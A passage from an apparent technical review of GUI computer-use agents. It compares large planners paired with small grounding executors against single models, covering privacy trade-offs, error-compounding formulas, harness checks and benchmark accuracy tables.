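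A gate designed to prevent mistakes can reduce privacy. Younesi's gate requires more confidence before the small model may change or delete data, so it sends more of those actions to the larger model. Coati's default setting sends text entry to the larger model. MAI-UI's privacy monitor would keep some of the same steps on the device. A payment, for example, is both private and risky to get wrong, so a developer has to decide whether to prioritize privacy or accuracy.

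Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, try to reduce what the cloud model sees at each step. Their agent reads the screen as structured text:

1. A program divides the screen's elements into at least three blocks, following the app's layout.
2. A local model suggests a subtask for each block, with instructions not to reveal the elements themselves.
3. The cloud model, GPT-4o, picks one of these subtasks or writes a better one.
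4. The local model ranks the blocks by how useful they are for that subtask, and the device uploads the top one.
5. The cloud model chooses an action, or asks for the next block if it needs more information.

To update a contact's phone number, for instance, the agent can upload the phone number field without the email address and birthday.

| | DroidTask, 143 tasks | AndroidLab, 98 tasks |
|---|---|---|
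| Local model | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Success, local model alone | 32.9% | 5.1% |
| Success, CORE | 69.2% | 41.8% |
| Success, GPT-4o with the full screen | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| Cut in uploaded elements | 55.6% | 30.0% |

The loss in success is seven tasks on DroidTask and three on AndroidLab. The cloud model must be able to request more than the top block. When it received only that block, success on DroidTask fell to 36.4%.

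The reduction varies by kind of information. On AndroidLab, with Gemma as the local model, CORE uploaded 62% fewer sensitive elements about locations and schedules than GPT-4o received with the full screen, but only 26% fewer about contacts and messages and 12% fewer about finance and security (90 instead of 102). These figures cover only steps on which CORE and GPT-4o made the same decision on the same screen, and they don't count anything private in the suggested subtasks.

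CORE needs at least two cloud calls for every action, so it doesn't save any. It used about as many cloud tokens as GPT-4o alone and took roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, even with its local models on a desktop graphics card. Bai and colleagues cite another agent, SenseAct, that exposed 65.5% less screen content. SenseAct gives each action an expected result and checks for it afterwards, so it consults the large model less often.

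## Does a small executor stay useful as large models improve?

A small executor helps most when the planner can't accurately locate targets on the screen. Many frontier models had this problem in 2024 and 2025, but the best ones now locate targets more accurately than the best small grounding models. The remaining reasons to use a separate executor are mainly price, speed and where the models run. Few published tests measure how much a small executor improves results with a current planner.

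### The upgrade argument

A trained executor can work with each new planner, so the pair can improve without retraining, as it did when GPT-5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as LAMO-3B's planner. A team that has trained its own end-to-end agent must repeat the training on each new base model.

Easy upgrades are a reason to prefer a planner-executor pairing to a custom end-to-end model, but they don't show that the pairing beats its own planner working alone, since a developer can upgrade a general model just as easily. For example, anyone who switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 gained 19 points on OSWorld-Verified without training anything.

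### The limit set by the executor

A better planner stops helping once most failures come from the executor. Under the formula for compounding errors, the success rate on a task of n actions is at most eⁿ even with a perfect planner, where e is the executor's accuracy per action. For 15 actions, that limit is 74% at e = 0.98 and 46% at e = 0.95.

Real agents can recover. Let r be the probability that the planner notices a miss and gets the agent back to where it can try again. The probability s that an action eventually succeeds is

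s = e + (1 − e) · r · s

The first term covers a hit on the first attempt, and the second covers a miss, a repair and another try. Solving for s gives

s = e / (1 − (1 − e)r)

The limit for the whole task is now sⁿ. For 15 actions:

| Executor's accuracy (e) | No repairs | Half of misses repaired | 90% of misses repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 44% | 85% |
| 95% | 46% | 68% | 92% |
| 98% | 74% | 86% | 97% |

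A 90%-accurate executor whose planner repairs nine in ten of its misses does about as well as a 98%-accurate one whose planner repairs half. A better planner can therefore improve the system's performance without any change to the executor. Duan and colleagues report that Apple's grounder is just over 90% accurate on held-out test data, which would be too low for long tasks without frequent repairs.

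Some misses can't be fixed, however. The agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. A grounder may also miss the same target every time, as GTA1's did in the search-engine task. If an executor is 95% accurate and 40% of its misses are on targets it can never hit, 2% of all actions fail however often it retries. Even a planner that detects every miss can then complete at most 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of 15-action tasks, unless it finds another route, such as a keyboard shortcut.

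A stronger planner may not be better at repairs either, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low recovery rate in *How GUI Agents Fail* suggests.

### Repairs through the harness

The harness can also make misses easier to notice. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes the openJiuwen agent's checks after each action and argues that they matter because an uncaught error becomes the starting point for every later step. If the harness can't bring the right window to the front, it reports a failure and sends no click. Otherwise it returns a success mark and a new screenshot of the window.

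The success mark means only that the click reached the chosen point. A click on the wrong button also gets a success mark, so the model still has to detect the mistake from the screenshot.

Removing these checks had no clear effect on the score. But on 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, it raised the agent's requests to see the screen from 61 to 195 and its estimated cost from $31 to $48. The checks therefore mainly made it cheaper for the model to inspect its work.

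A large planner paired with a small executor could use the same harness, with the picture going to the planner. One safeguard might work less well, because the harness blocks a failing call only after exact repetitions, and a grounder that returned slightly different coordinates each time would get past it. The team tested only Opus 5, so it is unclear how much these checks would help a weaker model.

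### The case for one model

Sang and colleagues describe the move to a single model as part of a wider change in AI agents. Developers used to supply planning, tool use and memory through code around the model, but reinforcement learning has increasingly built these abilities into the model itself. Early examples are planning in OpenAI's o1 and tool use in o3. On this view, a separate grounder in a GUI agent would be another external part that better training makes unnecessary.

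Passing instructions from the planner to the executor also introduces errors, and a planner that can already locate a button gains nothing by describing it to a less accurate executor.

*CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that works mainly through text commands. Its developers added one agent to plan and another to check the result. On OSWorld tasks, the planning agent often wrote inaccurate criteria for success, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already checked their own answers. These results are evidence against adding helpers to a strong model, although neither helper was a small executor.

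### The same planner with and without an executor

The most direct test is to run one planner alone and then with a small executor. Planners from 2024 and 2025 gained a great deal:

| Planner | Executor | Test | Planner alone | With executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OS-Atlas-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.8% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | GoClick, 0.8B | AndroidControl sample | 19.5% | 42.5% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 23.0% | 51.0% |
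| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LAMO-3B | AndroidWorld | 31.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LAMO-3B | MiniWoB++ | 71.0% | 77.2% |

The first row comes from *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which also lists OS-Atlas-7B at 18.9% by itself. The pair did far better than either model alone because GPT-4o suggested which parts of the screen to search and OS-Atlas found the target there. An executor adds little when the planner can already hit most of the targets, as the last row shows.

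Comparable tests of 2026 planners are hard to find. Duan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and other large planners, but always with a separate grounding step, so their results don't show how these models would do alone. The ConPAct experiments on OSWorld are closer to such a comparison. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well alone as it did when serving as both planner and executor. A small executor would probably have to click more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol to raise that score.

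### Grounding scores on ScreenSpot-Pro

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores for three frontier models. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results for methods that spend extra computation on each target, often by zooming in. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the 4-billion-parameter grounder it introduces and for Qwen3.7-Max, a very large general model. The table combines these with scores from Shi and colleagues and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*.

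| Model | Parameters | Without extra steps | With zooming or other extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | 92.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 87.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 76.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | – | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | over 1 trillion | 55.1% | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 27 billion | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| KV-Ground-8B | 8 billion | – | 80.9% |
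| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 8 billion | – | 80.1% |
| GroundAnything | 4 billion | 76.0% | – |
| BiGrounder-4B | 4 billion | 66.6% | – |

GPT-6 Astra misses about 7 targets in 100, while the best small grounder in the table misses about 19. Using that grounder to click for Astra would more than double the misses on screens like these. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below the small grounder, but Sol could also zoom in, and GPT-5.5 reached 87.9% by doing so.

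The large model Qwen3.7-Max was less accurate. About a tenth of its answers were unreadable, but it would have scored under 66% even if all of those had been hits. A planner with this accuracy could still benefit from GroundAnything.

Small differences between rows mean little because the teams used different prompts and settings. For example, Shi and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-9B at 65.2%, while Yu and colleagues measured it at 53.1%.

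Small general models are also catching up with specialised grounders. BiGrounder training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by more than seven points but raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B's by only half a point, from 65.2% to 65.7%. The Qwen3.5-9B experiment used much less training data, so newer models may have more to gain than this result suggests. GroundAnything shows that specialised training can still produce a very good small grounder.

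### When the large models overtook the grounders

Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, tested many large and small models on the same 1,500 screenshots. A third show spreadsheets, a third show text documents, and the rest come from interfaces for 100 professional applications. The results show how quickly OpenAI's models improved:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional applications | Average |
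|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 50.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 31.4% | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| UI-Ins-7B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 62.2% | 42.3% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

UI-Ins-7B was GPT-5's executor in the 2025 phone pairings. In professional applications, it found 42 percentage points more of the targets than GPT-5, so it made sense to let it do the clicking. GPT-5.6 Sol now finds about 20 points more than UI-Ins-7B, so a developer who upgraded the planner but kept the executor would have an agent that finds fewer targets than the planner would alone. Replacing UI-Ins-7B with UI-Venus-2-9B would narrow the gap in professional applications to about eight points.

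A pairing would lose less than the averages suggest, because the planner could do the reasoning that some tasks require. UI-Venus-2-9B found only 3.0% of spreadsheet cells described by their distance from another cell, but at least 89% of cells and headers that the instruction identified directly. A planner could work out that the target is D17 and tell the grounder to click D17.

The text scores also need a correction, because 134 of the 500 text tasks require the model to draw a box around a passage, and grounders that return only a point automatically fail them. On the other 366 tasks, UI-Venus-2-9B found about 35% of the targets and Claude Fable 5 about 75%. This gap would remain if a planner directed UI-Venus-2-9B, because no description from the planner can make it precise enough to place a cursor between two letters.

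Large models can also look much worse than they are. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1%, but 78.1% after Sacco and colleagues converted its coordinates. The prompt specified pixels, but the model usually gave positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000. The centre of a 1,024 by 768 pixel screen is (500, 500) on that grid and (512, 384) in pixels, so a harness that reads the grid position as pixels clicks 116 pixels too low. The small grounders had an advantage because each could use its own coordinate format. If a large planner seems unable to click anything, a developer should check the coordinate format before adding an executor.

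A large model's accuracy can also depend on reasoning, which takes time. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 77.7% to 67.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, fell from 72.7% to 51.6%, slightly below UI-Venus-2-9B. A fast small grounder could therefore still be useful to an agent that doesn't have time to reason about every click.

### Reasons to split if accuracy is equal

Cost is the clearest reason to keep a small executor, provided that it handles several actions per planner call. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With the token counts from the earlier 20-action example, a task would cost $1.50 with Astra alone, but $0.31 if Astra planned five actions at a time for a 3-billion-parameter executor. If a single 27-billion-parameter model could do the task, it would cost even less at Navigator n2's price.

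The time a small executor saves is harder to predict. Large models are also getting faster, so an executor that saves time with one planner may save little with the next. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score.

Splitting planning from execution can also make sense without a large model, because each small model can specialise. Duan and colleagues consider frontier models too expensive for everyday phone tasks, so both halves of Apple's agent are small models. *LocalLSTC* (2026) describes a locally run desktop agent that pairs Qwen3.5-9B as planner with the 7-billion-parameter GTA1 grounder.

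Another advantage is that a company can train a grounder on screenshots of its own software without access to the planner's parameters and without affecting the planner's other abilities. Protecting those abilities through separate training may matter less than it once did. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports that its 27-billion-parameter end-to-end model learned to operate interfaces while keeping the general reasoning ability of its base model.
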